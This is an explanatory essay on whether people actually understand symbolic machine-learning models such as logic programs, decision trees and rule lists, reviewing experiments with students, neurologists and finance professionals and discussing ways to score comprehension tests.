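# Readable and Comprehensible Models: Testing Whether People Understand Symbolic Explanations

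## What it means to read a model and to understand it

A symbolic model is a model that consists of explicit statements: a set of rules, a decision tree, a logic program, a logical formula. Machine learning can produce such models from data, and people often call them interpretable on the ground that a person can read them. Some researchers have gone further and tested whether readers can do anything with what they read, such as predict the model's output for a new case, name its concepts, learn from it or find its mistakes. Reading and understanding can differ even in a very small program. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, use this one:

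```
p(X,Y)  :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
father(john,mary).
mother(mary,harry).
```

They then ask whether `p(john,harry)` is true. Anyone who knows the notation can parse all five lines. A reader who understands them sees that `p` means "grandparent", or can answer questions about the family correctly without finding the word. Muggleton and colleagues took the idea from reading tests for schoolchildren, in which pupils study a short passage and answer questions whose answers the passage may only imply. Likewise, no line of the program states that John is Harry's grandparent, so the reader has to work it out.

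### Facts, rules and recursion

The last two lines are facts. `father(john,mary)` means that John is the father of Mary. The word `father` is a predicate, a named property or relation, and `john` and `mary` are constants that stand for particular people. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone.

The first three lines are rules. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", so the first rule means that X is `p` of Y if there is some Z such that X is `p1` of Z and Z is `p1` of Y. Either of the two rules for `p1` is enough on its own. To answer the question, a reader puts John in place of X and Harry in place of Y, and looks for a Z. Mary works because John is her father, which gives `p1(john,mary)`, and she is Harry's mother, which gives `p1(mary,harry)`. No Z works for `p(harry,john)`, so it counts as false under the closed world assumption, the usual convention that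 anything one cannot prove is false.

Even parsing takes some training. A variable keeps its meaning only within one rule, so Y stands for a grandchild in the first rule and a child in the second. Similarly, only a convention about argument order makes John the father rather than the son in `father(john,mary)`.

A rule is recursive if the predicate that it defines also appears among its own conditions. Keep `p1` as it is and replace the first rule with these two:

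```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Y).
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,W), p(W,Y).
```

Now `p` means "ancestor". A parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. To check a great-great-grandmother, the reader applies the second rule once per generation until the last one, which the first rule covers. The program is hardly longer than the one for grandparents, but it covers any number of generations, and the reader has to keep track of their place in the chain. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues describe it as low in textual complexity and high in cognitive complexity in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*.

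### Programs that a machine writes

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that outputs programs of this kind. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, explain the task with four people. The system receives background knowledge: Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. It also receives one positive example (Alice is happy) and three negative ones (the others are not). It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply the positive example and none of the negative ones. "Lego builders are happy" wrongly covers Bob, "people who enjoy Lego are happy" wrongly covers Claire, and "estate agents are happy" leaves out Alice. "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy" fits all four people, so the system can return it. Real data contain errors, so most systems instead look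 for rules that cover as many positive and as few negative examples as possible.

Sometimes the background knowledge lacks a useful concept. Suppose a system is given only `father` and `mother` and has to learn "grandparent". It needs four rules, one for each combination (father of a father, father of a mother and so on), and eight for "great-grandparent". If it can define a new predicate for "father or mother", it needs only three rules in either case. Adding and defining a predicate that the background knowledge does not contain is called predicate invention. The system has no name for the new predicate, so it prints a placeholder such as `p1` or `inv`.

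Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, argue that these placeholders make programs hard to understand, especially long ones, and hinder debugging. In one of their examples, the ILP system POPPER learned when one place is reachable from another. It invented `inv1`, which holds between two places if a road or a one-way street joins them. A person would call such places "directly connected", but has to work that out from the definition. Researchers are also still working on how machines can invent predicates and learn recursive programs. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) treats both as central to learning that builds on itself, and criticizes existing systems for typically relying on templates or declarations that fix in advance which programs they can find.

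### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if it uses sample data to improve its performance on later data. It meets the strong criterion if it also communicates what it has learned "in explicit symbolic form". It meets the ultra-strong criterion if that communication is also "operationally effective". According to Schmid and colleagues, this requires the user to understand the result and its consequences. Muggleton and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the system teach its hypothesis to a person who then performs better than someone who has studied the training data alone.

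A system that learns the concept "grandparent" meets the weak criterion if it sorts new pairs of relatives more accurately after seeing more examples. It meets the strong criterion as soon as it prints its three rules, even if nobody reads them. The printout is enough to check the strong criterion but not the ultra-strong one, which depends on what people do after seeing the rules.

A readable program can fail to help its readers in at least two ways. They may never work out what `p1` does, and so answer no better than before. Or they may understand the program perfectly but gain nothing from it, because the concept is so easy that they would have learned it from the examples alone. In the second case, the program is comprehensible but still fails Michie's ultra-strong criterion. A high score from readers therefore does not by itself show that the program helped them.

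Schmid and colleagues wrote that ILP systems clearly meet the weak and strong criteria, but that hardly anyone had checked the ultra-strong one. Elsewhere in machine learning, the standard definition, Tom Mitchell's from 1997, dropped any requirement that the output be symbolic or that people understand it. It requires only that a program's performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improve with experience. Muggleton (2024), in *Inductive Programming Lecture 6 Comprehensibility*, explains that statistical machine learning followed Mitchell because it was unclear how to measure comprehensibility. Accuracy can be measured by counting errors on held-out data, but there was no agreed way to measure understanding. Bratko, in *Machine Learning*, was already complaining about the neglect of comprehensibility in 1997. He wrote that users in difficult fields often hardly care about prediction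 and want to learn something about their domain from the induced description, but that formalising interpretability was "a completely new challenge".

The difficulty of measurement is probably only part of the explanation. Mitchell's wording leaves the measure open, so a researcher could have chosen readers' test scores. Symbolic researchers also had little reason to look for a test if they thought the answer was obvious. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) argue that people in the field rarely addressed interpretability directly because they often equated it with the presence of rules or trees. For example, Cropper and Dumančić write that logic programs can be "easily read by humans" because logic resembles natural language, although they cite the experiments on ultra-strong learning in a footnote.

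### Readable, comprehensible, plausible

Readable, comprehensible and plausible mean different things. A model is readable if someone who knows the notation can parse each of its statements. It is comprehensible if a specified group of people can use it correctly on new cases, as measured by a test. It is plausible if a reader finds it believable, whether or not they can apply it. Fürnkranz and colleagues make much the same distinctions, and also call a model justifiable if it agrees with what the user already knows.

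The recursive ancestor program shows that being able to read a program does not guarantee understanding it. In a family-relations experiment by Schmid and colleagues, every participant had passed a course in Prolog, the main logic programming language, yet those who gave this program a wrong name answered on average only about three of seven questions correctly. The program's plausibility hardly matters here, because it defines something called `p` and so makes no claim about the world that a reader could believe or doubt.

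People can use a model without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. A child with a calendar could apply this rule correctly, but people will not believe it. A model that always predicts the most common outcome is just as easy to use and usually about as unconvincing.

Plausibility without comprehension is the more worrying combination, because readers don't notice that they are missing anything. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt that they understood an AI system's behaviour after seeing explanations of it, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had earlier found, similarly, that people believe they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. *Comprehension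 Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that participants found explanations easiest when they understood the stated content well but the unstated implications badly, which should worry anyone who relies on ratings.

Rules can have the same problem. Fürnkranz and colleagues give several that a program derived from data about the quality of living in cities. Users liked the rule that quality of living is high if many events take place in the city, but not the rule that it is high if someone has made at least one record there and the city has at least 22 companies or organisations. Fürnkranz and colleagues consider all of these rules easy to apply, but the first seems harder than they suggest. As printed, it gives no number for "many", so two readers could sort the same city differently, whereas the unpopular rule gives the same answer to everyone who has the right figures. People may even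 prefer rules that are harder to use.

### Which readers, and for what task

Comprehensibility depends on both the program and the group of people reading it, and the measure that Muggleton and colleagues define takes both as inputs. They call a predicate name public for a group if everyone in the group already knows the concept, and private otherwise. `father` is public for almost any group. `anthracene`, the name of a molecule made of three fused rings, is public for chemists but private for most other people, even though it is in the dictionary. When Gentili and colleagues asked 14 people to score names that language models had proposed for unnamed predicates, they left out the rules about chemical rings because only an expert in the field could have judged those names reliably.

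Training in the notation also matters. Of 16 computer science students at Imperial College London with a strong background in Prolog, 13 answered every question about the family programs correctly, far better than the less experienced students did in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because one group worked on paper and the other online. But both groups read the same programs, so neither group's score alone can be treated as the measure of how comprehensible those programs are.

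A claim that someone understands a model also needs to state the task. Cropper and Dumančić quote a rule from early work on drug design, which King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, places in a study of variants of the antibiotic trimethoprim. The rule is that drug A is more active than drug B if B has no added chemical groups at positions 4 and 5 and a very flexible one at position 3, while A's group at position 3 is less flexible, has a polarisability of 1 and donates no hydrogen. Someone with a table of these properties and no knowledge of chemistry could apply the rule without error. Cropper and Dumančić value such rules because domain experts can gain insight from them, but applying the rule correctly is no evidence of that insight. Explaining the rule and checking whether it is true are different tasks from applying it.

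So a claim of comprehensibility says little until it names the readers and the task, and new papers still leave both out. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, use language models to invent predicates with meaningful names in place of `inv_1` and `inv_2`. They call a learned rule for the straight flush in poker, built from `has_all_same_suit` and `has_consecutive_ranks`, "immediately comprehensible", and report no test of the rules with people. Perhaps it is, to a poker player. But consider their rule for a simpler hand:

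```
one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
```

The system learned to distinguish each poker hand only from lower-ranked hands, so its definition of `one_pair` also covers a full house, which contains cards of the same rank. A poker player asked whether `one_pair` holds for a full house would likely say no, because the player knows what the name means. Someone who has never played poker and has only the definition to go by would probably answer correctly that it does.

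## Whether domain experts understand and accept readable rules

Testing a symbolic model on people starts with choosing the readers and the task. A doctor on a ward needs to apply a rule to a patient, a medical student needs to learn from it, and a maintainer needs to change it without breaking the other rules. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) separate explanations that justify a particular decision from explanations that teach people how a system decides in general, and find that research has largely ignored the second kind.

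People who call rules interpretable usually have domain experts in mind as readers. Fürnkranz and colleagues say the main advantage of rules is that experts with no background in machine learning can interpret them directly. But an expert who can read the notation may still not understand or accept a rule. The rule may use concepts that play no part in the expert's practice, leave out the reasons for its advice, split one idea into many conditions, or contradict something the expert knows.

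### Rules without reasons

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections. People wrote its if-then rules by hand, and it explained its advice by displaying the rules it had used. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he joined the project in January 1975, was soon confused by the medical jargon, and by April had written an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?"

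The rule is not to prescribe tetracycline to patients under seven. It omits the reason, which is that the drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them permanently. A student who knows only the rule can apply it without a mistake, but a doctor who also knows the reason can see when to break it, for instance if no other drug will stop a deadly infection.

In 1983 Clancey published a longer analysis of three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules left out. Support knowledge justifies a rule, as the fact about teeth does. Structural knowledge is about how the parts of the subject, and therefore the rules, fit together. Strategic knowledge is about how to approach a case, such as what to ask first. The order of a rule's conditions can reflect a strategy that the rule doesn't state. Suppose a rule checks whether the patient is an adult before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic.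 The order makes no logical difference, but it stops the program from asking whether a young child is an alcoholic. Someone who did not write the rule might reorder the conditions and bring that question back. According to Muggleton and colleagues, Clancey doubted that a uniform, loosely structured set of if-then associations could encode expert knowledge once people other than the author had to modify the rules or teach from them.

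Experts may not notice what a rule leaves out. MYCIN's rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside did not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A specialist would supply that from memory, but a novice could not, so a rule that is clear to the people who wrote it can be poor material for teaching.

Clancey's argument rests on an insider's analysis of one system rather than on test scores, but it probably applies more strongly to learned rules. Somebody could have asked MYCIN's physicians why they avoided tetracycline. When a learning program finds conditions that correlate with an outcome in the data, there may be nobody who knows why.

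### One idea in many conditions

A simple idea can also disappear because the notation has no way to express it in one piece. Take points in a square, with x and y both between 0 and 1, and call a point "above" if y is greater than x. The boundary is the diagonal line y = x. A standard decision tree can only compare one variable at a time with a fixed number, so its boundaries run horizontally or vertically, and it has to approximate the diagonal by a staircase. With four steps, the tree amounts to this:

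```
if x < 0.25          and y > 0.125 then above
if 0.25 <= x < 0.50  and y > 0.375 then above
if 0.50 <= x < 0.75  and y > 0.625 then above
if x >= 0.75         and y > 0.875 then above
otherwise below
```

These rules misclassify about 6% of the square, in small triangles between the stairs and the diagonal. With n equal steps, each step leaves two triangles whose short sides are 1/(2n) long, so the total error is 1/(4n). Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 steps, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250.

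Anyone can apply these rules, but none of them states that y is greater than x. If x is a household's yearly income and y is its debt, a lender would think "they owe more than they earn", but would have to work that out from 25 pairs of thresholds. Sheh and Monteath use the diagonal to argue that such a tree is no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. That seems too strong for four steps, since a patient reader could plot them and see the line. It is more convincing for 250 steps, or for a boundary in a dozen variables, which nobody can plot. The remedy is to give the learner conditions that suit the problem. Here, it would need only one rule if it had a condition that compares x and y directly.

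Early researchers used ID3, a program that learns decision trees, to classify chess endgame positions by how many moves a player needs to force a win. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts had difficulty understanding the resulting tree because it was so complex. The researchers had chosen the board attributes carefully, so unfamiliar vocabulary was probably not the whole problem. Players think in plans, such as driving the king to the edge of the board, and a long series of tests on single attributes may carry out a plan without naming it. But Ai and colleagues mention the episode only in passing and don't report how many experts took part or what they were asked, so the evidence is anecdotal.

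Researchers responded by looking for ways to simplify trees without losing accuracy. One early inductive logic programming (ILP) system for endgames allowed only about seven clauses in the definition of any predicate, based on a well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. Such limits reduce the size of a model but don't supply a concept it lacks. If a tree approximates that concept through a series of splits, using fewer splits only makes the approximation coarser.

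### Rules that contradict what doctors know

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, looked at rules that were short and easy to apply but that made little sense to neurologists. Their data came from patients who had taken two standard screening tests for dementia, with questions about the date, nearby places, a memorised address and so on. In practice, doctors add up the score and compare the total with a threshold. The rule learner FOCL instead picked out single questions and combined them with age and education. It produced decision lists, in which the reader goes down the list and uses the first rule that fits. One of them amounts to this:

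```
NORMAL    if education > 5 years
          and patient does not know the date
          and patient does not know a nearby street
else
NORMAL    if patient needed > 2 repetitions to learn the address
          and age > 86
else
NORMAL    if education > 9 years
          and < 2 mistakes in recalling the address
else
IMPAIRED
```

The first rule counts not knowing the date as a sign of health, and the second counts slow learning and old age as signs of health. FOCL can include such conditions because it builds a rule one condition at a time and evaluates each new condition only on the patients who satisfy the earlier ones. Few patients remain towards the end of a rule, so a useless question can seem informative by chance. Often several questions also separate the patients about equally well, and FOCL has no way to pick the sensible one.

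Pazzani and colleagues therefore let the user specify in advance the direction in which each variable should affect the prediction (for example, more errors mean a higher risk) and made FOCL discard any condition that went the other way. These constraints did not reduce accuracy. Over 50 random splits of the data, FOCL classified 90.7% of patients correctly with them and 90.6% without them. The unconstrained lists had contained an average of 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 went against the expected direction.

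The researchers also reversed all the constraints, so that FOCL had to treat old age, for instance, as a sign of health. It still got 88.1% right, slightly better than the 86.7% for C4.5, a widely used tree learner, without constraints. Evidently, a model can be highly accurate and still use rules that an expert would consider absurd.

Two neurologists each received 32 decision lists on separate sheets in random order, 16 with the constraints and 16 without, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients. One neurologist, who had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed at comprehensible rules, gave the unconstrained lists an average of 3.25 and the constrained ones 5.56. The other, who had no connection with the project and did not know its aim, gave them averages of 0.25 and 2.38. The ratings correlated more strongly with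 the number of backwards conditions (0.43 and 0.62 in absolute value) than with the total number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02).

Both differences in rating are statistically significant, but the calculation treats the lists as the sample, so it supports a conclusion about how these two neurologists would rate other such lists, not about other neurologists. The independent neurologist would also hardly have used even the better lists, and a constrained list printed in the paper suggests why. Its last rule before the default classes everyone with more than 17 years of education as normal. The rule follows the declared direction, since more education goes with a lower risk, but someone with that much education would pass the screening even after getting every question wrong.

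Despite the paper's title, its survey measured the neurologists' willingness to use the lists, not whether they understood them. Neither neurologist had to apply a list to a patient. They may have rated the bad lists near zero because they understood them perfectly well. A later study, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (published in 2001, online in 2018), added a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability, and again measured willingness. Experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which were again at least as accurate.

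### Whether shorter rules are more believable

Doctors may also reject a rule because it seems too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues recount a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules for this reason. They preferred the output of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model. That output showed a weight for every attribute and separated the attributes that supported the diagnosis from those that counted against it.

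Most rule-learning algorithms are designed to favour short rules because long ones can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that people need not share this preference when they judge how plausible a rule is. The rule "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo, but a description that adds the size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better picture of the animal. Prior knowledge may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students found larger models more understandable in a domain they were likely to know (labour), and smaller models more understandable in one they were unlikely to know (contact lenses).

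Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five crowdsourcing experiments with 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants saw two rules, usually a short one and a long one that covered a similar number of cases, and indicated on a five-point scale which was more plausible. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and mushrooms. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The researchers chose topics on which participants could understand a rule but not check it, so the results reflect ordinary people's hunches, not expert judgment.

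In the first experiment, participants tended to prefer the longer rule for mushrooms and cities. The correlation between length and plausibility (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. It was close to zero for traffic and films, and people did not significantly favour shorter rules in any domain.

Some of the preference for longer rules came from misreading. In ordinary English, "he invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both, and participants may read the conditions of a rule in the same loose way. For the second experiment, the researchers added test questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true at once. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. These were English-speaking workers with good records on the platform, yet many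 apparently could not be relied on to read "and" as meaning that every condition must hold. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules vanished for cities (−0.03) and shrank to 0.28 for mushrooms.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy, in which people think it more probable that a woman called Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The analogy is imperfect because an extra condition in the if-part of a rule narrows its claim. For example, "all English-language films from 2010 are bad" is at least as likely to be true as "all English-language films are bad", because the broader claim implies the narrower one. Someone who prefers the longer rule may therefore be reasoning well.

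Participants made a clearer mistake in the third experiment, where they also learned how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. For example, one rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and a longer one about 29 of 55 (53%). Plausibility correlated with the percentage (0.24) but not significantly with the number of films (−0.08). So a higher percentage can make a rule seem more plausible even if the rule rests on far fewer cases.

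### Accepting a rule because it fits

People who accept a rule may only be recognising their own opinion, and the fourth experiment gives this some support. Fürnkranz and colleagues had people rate how relevant each single condition seemed, and rules with more relevant-looking conditions came across as more plausible. For rules about cities, plausibility had a correlation of 0.29 with the average relevance of a rule's conditions and 0.31 with the relevance of its most relevant condition, so one relevant-looking condition may be enough to make a rule seem plausible. Only the traffic rules showed no such effect. In earlier work by the same group, people trusted a rule more if its conditions belonged together. They would accept that life is good in a European capital of culture with many book publishers, but were more doubtful about a capital of culture where people had founded many airlines.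 None of these judgments required participants to work out what a rule predicts.

The same objection applies to the neurologists' ratings. The constraints built medical opinion into the rules, so it is unsurprising that the neurologists preferred those rules.

Agreement with experts still has value, because neurologists' beliefs about dementia rest on far more patients than the 200 behind each decision list, and many of the backwards conditions were probably accidents of sampling. But as Bratko observed, users may want to learn something from a model, and a test of acceptance penalizes the rules that could teach them something. Pazzani and colleagues would have tolerated the violations if accuracy had depended on them, and thought such violations might even lead to new insights.

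Researchers can test understanding and acceptance separately by asking experts what a rule concludes about a case, and then whether they agree. For example, the decision list above classes a patient as normal who has eight years of schooling and knows neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. A neurologist who gives that answer has understood the list, even if they then reject it as nonsense. The test needs cases where the rule and the expert disagree, because the expert could answer the others correctly without reading the rule.

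### Finance professionals and AI researchers

Researchers seldom test working professionals with questions that have right and wrong answers. The studies of logic programs used mostly students, and the plausibility experiments deliberately avoided experts. Fürnkranz and colleagues also note that an influential 2011 comparison of model formats by Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether its participants knew anything about the models' subject.

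A recent exception is *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), which covers loan defaults and online fraud. For loans, the researchers started with an equation that multiplies 42 features, each raised to some power. They cut it to seven features and rewrote it in three simpler formats. The directional rule is a sentence that predicts default when total interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on through the seven features. The scorecard gives each condition one to five points and flags a loan at 11 points out of 17. The tally flags a loan if at least six of the seven conditions hold.

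The analysis covers 34 respondents, of whom 14 had a background in finance or risk (three of these also did AI research) and 20 were other AI researchers. They correctly identified how a given condition affects the prediction 92–100% of the time across the four formats. The question was easy because the word "high" or "low", or the sign of an exponent, indicated the answer, and nobody had to combine seven conditions to decide on a loan. The scores show that both groups could read a line of the model, but not that they could use the model.

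Their preferences for practical use went in opposite directions:

| Preferred format | Finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Short equation | 14% | 10% |

Each person chose once for loans and once for fraud, so the 57% is about 16 of 28 choices, and the exact figures could easily change in a larger sample. But the gap between the groups is wide enough to take seriously. A developer who tested formats on colleagues would probably have picked the wrong one for the bank.

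It is less clear whether the finance professionals picked a format they could use. As printed, the directional rule has no cut-off for "high" and no instructions for a loan that meets only five of the seven conditions. The classifier behind it multiplies and divides the feature values and compares the result with a threshold, which readers could not work out from the printed rule. The scorecard and the tally also leave "high" undefined, but they specify how to combine the conditions. However, they predict much worse. The directional rule scored 0.64 on the loan data, the scorecard 0.33 and the tally 0.30, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.10 and a perfect model scores 1. Respondents did not see these figures, so neither group was weighing convenience against accuracy.

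Lumadjeng and colleagues call their human study exploratory and note that it measured stated preferences, not use in actual decisions. They also do not report whether the finance professionals believed the rules, although there was reason to object to them. The loan rule counts a high income towards default, which many lenders would find as backwards as the neurologists found a rule that counts forgetting the date in a patient's favor. In the fraud scorecard, one value of the customer's sex adds one point, while a widely shared internet address adds five. Their exponents in the equation are 0.01 and 0.56, so sex has almost no influence on the original prediction. It gets a whole point only because every condition on the card must get at least one. A compliance officer could read the scorecard correctly, reject it because of the point for sex, and still misunderstand how the original model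 works.

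## How to turn understanding into a score

To score how well someone understands a rule, a tester needs questions with right and wrong answers, which rules out asking whether the person would follow it. Schmid, Muggleton and their co-authors took their inspiration from school reading tests. In one such test, children read that people long believed chimpanzees were the cleverest animals after man, but that there is now proof that dolphins may be even cleverer. The children then answer a question about which animals people think may be the cleverest. A child's score is the share of questions answered correctly, and Schmid, Muggleton and their co-authors define comprehensibility as the same kind of score.

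### The definition and its three companions

Schmid and colleagues write the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as C(S,P). It is the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases, after brief study and "without further sight" of the program. The new cases should be a random sample from the domain that the program describes. If 20 people answer ten questions each and get 150 of the 200 right, C(S,P) is 0.75. They also define three related measures:

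- Inspection time, T(S,P), is the mean time that people spend studying P before they apply it.
- Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is the proportion of times that people give the correct public name to a predicate p when they see its definition under a private name.
- Naming time, N(S,p), is the mean time that they study the program before they give a public name.

A tester has to pick cases so that "true" and "false" are about equally common, because purely random sampling can give a high score to someone who always gives the same answer. The family tree in the experiment has 17 people and therefore 289 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves. Only 16 of those pairs are a grandparent and a grandchild. Someone who answered "false" every time would be right on 273 pairs and score 94% without reading the program.

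A mean score can also describe nobody in the group. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people predicted how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve had a heatmap highlighting the part behind the decision, but people were given no written rules. The 51 people with fully accurate heatmaps got 69% right on average, but 23 of them scored at least 80%, while many others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. It is more accurate to say that some of them understood how the AI decided and others didn't than to say that they all understood 69% of it.

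### One program, eight questions

The definition mentions only classification, but testers have used many other tasks. The small program below shows how these tasks differ. In it, `different(X,Y)` means that X and Y are different people.

```
p(X,Y) :- q(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
q(X,Y) :- parent(W,X), parent(W,Y), different(X,Y).
parent(ann,ben).   parent(ann,cara).
parent(ben,dan).   parent(cara,eve).   parent(cara,finn).
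```

| Task | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | Is `p(cara,dan)` true? | Yes |
| Find values | For which Y is `p(ben,Y)` true? | Eve and Finn |
| Forward simulation | Cara's husband is called Gus, and Dan calls him uncle. What will the program output for `p(gus,dan)`? | False |
| Change the outcome | Which facts could you delete, one at a time, to make `p(cara,dan)` false? | Ann–Ben, Ann–Cara or Ben–Dan |
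| Check a general statement | Can `p(X,Y)` ever be true if the facts list no parent for X? | No |
| Describe in words | When is `p(X,Y)` true? Do not mention `q` or Z. | When X is a brother or sister of one of Y's parents |
| Name a concept | What would you call `q`? | Sibling |
| Transfer | Kim supervises Lee and Mia, and Lee supervises Noor. Who is to Noor as Cara is to Dan? | Mia |

A reader can classify a case by finding just one chain of facts that works. To find values, the reader has to search and know when the search is complete. Schmid and colleagues asked five classification questions and two value-finding questions about each program. The options for one value-finding question included Bill alone, Alice alone, and Bill and Alice together, so a reader who stopped at the first match got it wrong.

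Forward simulation and classification are the same task if the reader has the whole program and no opinion about the case. They differ when the reader knows something that the program does not contain, such as Cara's marriage. If a tester asks "Is Gus an uncle of Dan?", people will answer about families rather than about the program, just as a poker player could go wrong about `one_pair` and a full house. The tester has to ask what the program will output. Forward simulation also works when people never see the model itself, as in the heatmap study.

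Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, used several of these tasks with decision trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. Respondents classified an animal (98% correct), worked out which of its attributes would have to change to put it in another class (88%), and checked statements about a class against the tree (96%). They also had to discover what was unusual about a few members of a class, for instance that some birds in the tree do not fly (73%). Scores for the same kind of tree varied with the task, so a claim that people understood the trees is vague unless it names the task.

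Descriptions in words are harder to mark. Ai and colleagues used a five-level scale to mark people's accounts of a strategy in a disguised version of noughts and crosses. An answer that correctly mentions one element of the strategy, such as "This move gives me a pair", reaches level 1. Level 2 requires all the elements, and level 3 requires them without ambiguity and in the order the program uses them. At level 4, the person also explains that the move works because it makes two pairs and blocks the opponent, who then cannot win at once and can stop only one of the pairs. The scale makes marking more consistent, but level 3 seems too strict, because a player could understand the strategy perfectly and describe its parts in a different order.

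Naming is quicker to mark, but it works only if the concept has a name. Readers can call `q` "sibling", but English has no everyday word that covers both aunts and uncles, so a reader who fully understands `p` may have no name to give. Schmid and colleagues chose relations that participants already knew and left new concepts for later work.

The answer key can also be wrong. Both papers on the family experiment print this rule as a definition of "grandfather", with `p1` standing for "parent":

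```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

The rule means "parent of a father". It is true of Matilda and Harry in the family tree, where Matilda is Harry's grandmother. If participants saw the rule in this form and the raters expected "grandfather", a careful reader would have lost the point.

Transfer questions test whether people can recognise a structure in a new setting. In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues moved the grandparent program to an invented chemistry domain, keeping the pattern of facts but changing the names. This prevented people from using their knowledge of families to answer, but the experiment did not test transfer because the participants were new.

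### Whether the program stays in view

The definition includes the phrase "without further sight", but the experiment did not follow it. Participants first saw the facts, the family tree and the program on one page. The next page showed all of this again with the first question or the request for a name. So the published scores measure how well people can use a program they can still see, not how much they learned from studying it. Ai and colleagues later dropped "without further sight" from their version of the definition, which requires only "brief study of an explanation".

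Whether a test should show the program or hide it depends on how people will use the program. A nurse with a decision chart on the wall does not need to remember it, so a test that hid the chart would mostly measure memory. A student who has to recognise a pattern months later needs a test that hides the program. Scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable. A patient reader who can see the program can trace every case line by line, so a longer program mainly takes more time. The same reader may fail when the program is hidden because they forgot one condition out of ten.

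### Guessing and "don't know"

Each of the seven questions about a program also had a "don't know" option. Someone who always guesses instead can expect to get 2.5 of the five true-or-false questions and 0.5 of the two four-option questions right, for a score of 3 out of 7. As a group, the students who misnamed the ancestor program scored about what people who had never seen it might have scored by guessing.

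Testers can correct for guessing. On a question with k options, someone who guesses gets k − 1 wrong answers for every right one on average, so the usual correction subtracts 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. Suppose a test has five true-or-false questions and two four-option questions. A reader gets four true-or-false questions right and one wrong, gets one four-option question right, and ticks "don't know" on the other. The raw score is 5 out of 7, or 71%. The correction subtracts one point for the wrong true-or-false answer and nothing for the "don't know", which leaves 4 out of 7, or 57%.

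It also means that readers who honestly answer "don't know" score no worse on average than if they had guessed. A guess on the last question would have had a one-in-four chance of gaining a point and a three-in-four chance of losing a third of a point, which averages out to zero. Under the raw scoring that Schmid and colleagues used, a guess is worth a quarter of a point on average and "don't know" is worth nothing. This may explain why people in the chemistry experiment who had not yet seen the rules averaged 1.76 out of 7, well below the guessing level. Many of them probably declined to guess.

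The correction assumes that guessers have no favourite answer. In the printed questions for the grandparent program, four of the five true-or-false answers are "true", and the right answer to both four-option questions is the longest option, the one with two names. A participant who always ticked "true" and chose the longest option would get 6 out of 7, or 5 after correction. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* by using equal numbers of true and false answers in their yes-or-no tasks.

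Guessing also distorts comparisons between tasks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, reports the highest accuracy for spotting errors, but those questions had two answer choices, while questions about simulation and changed inputs had at least four.

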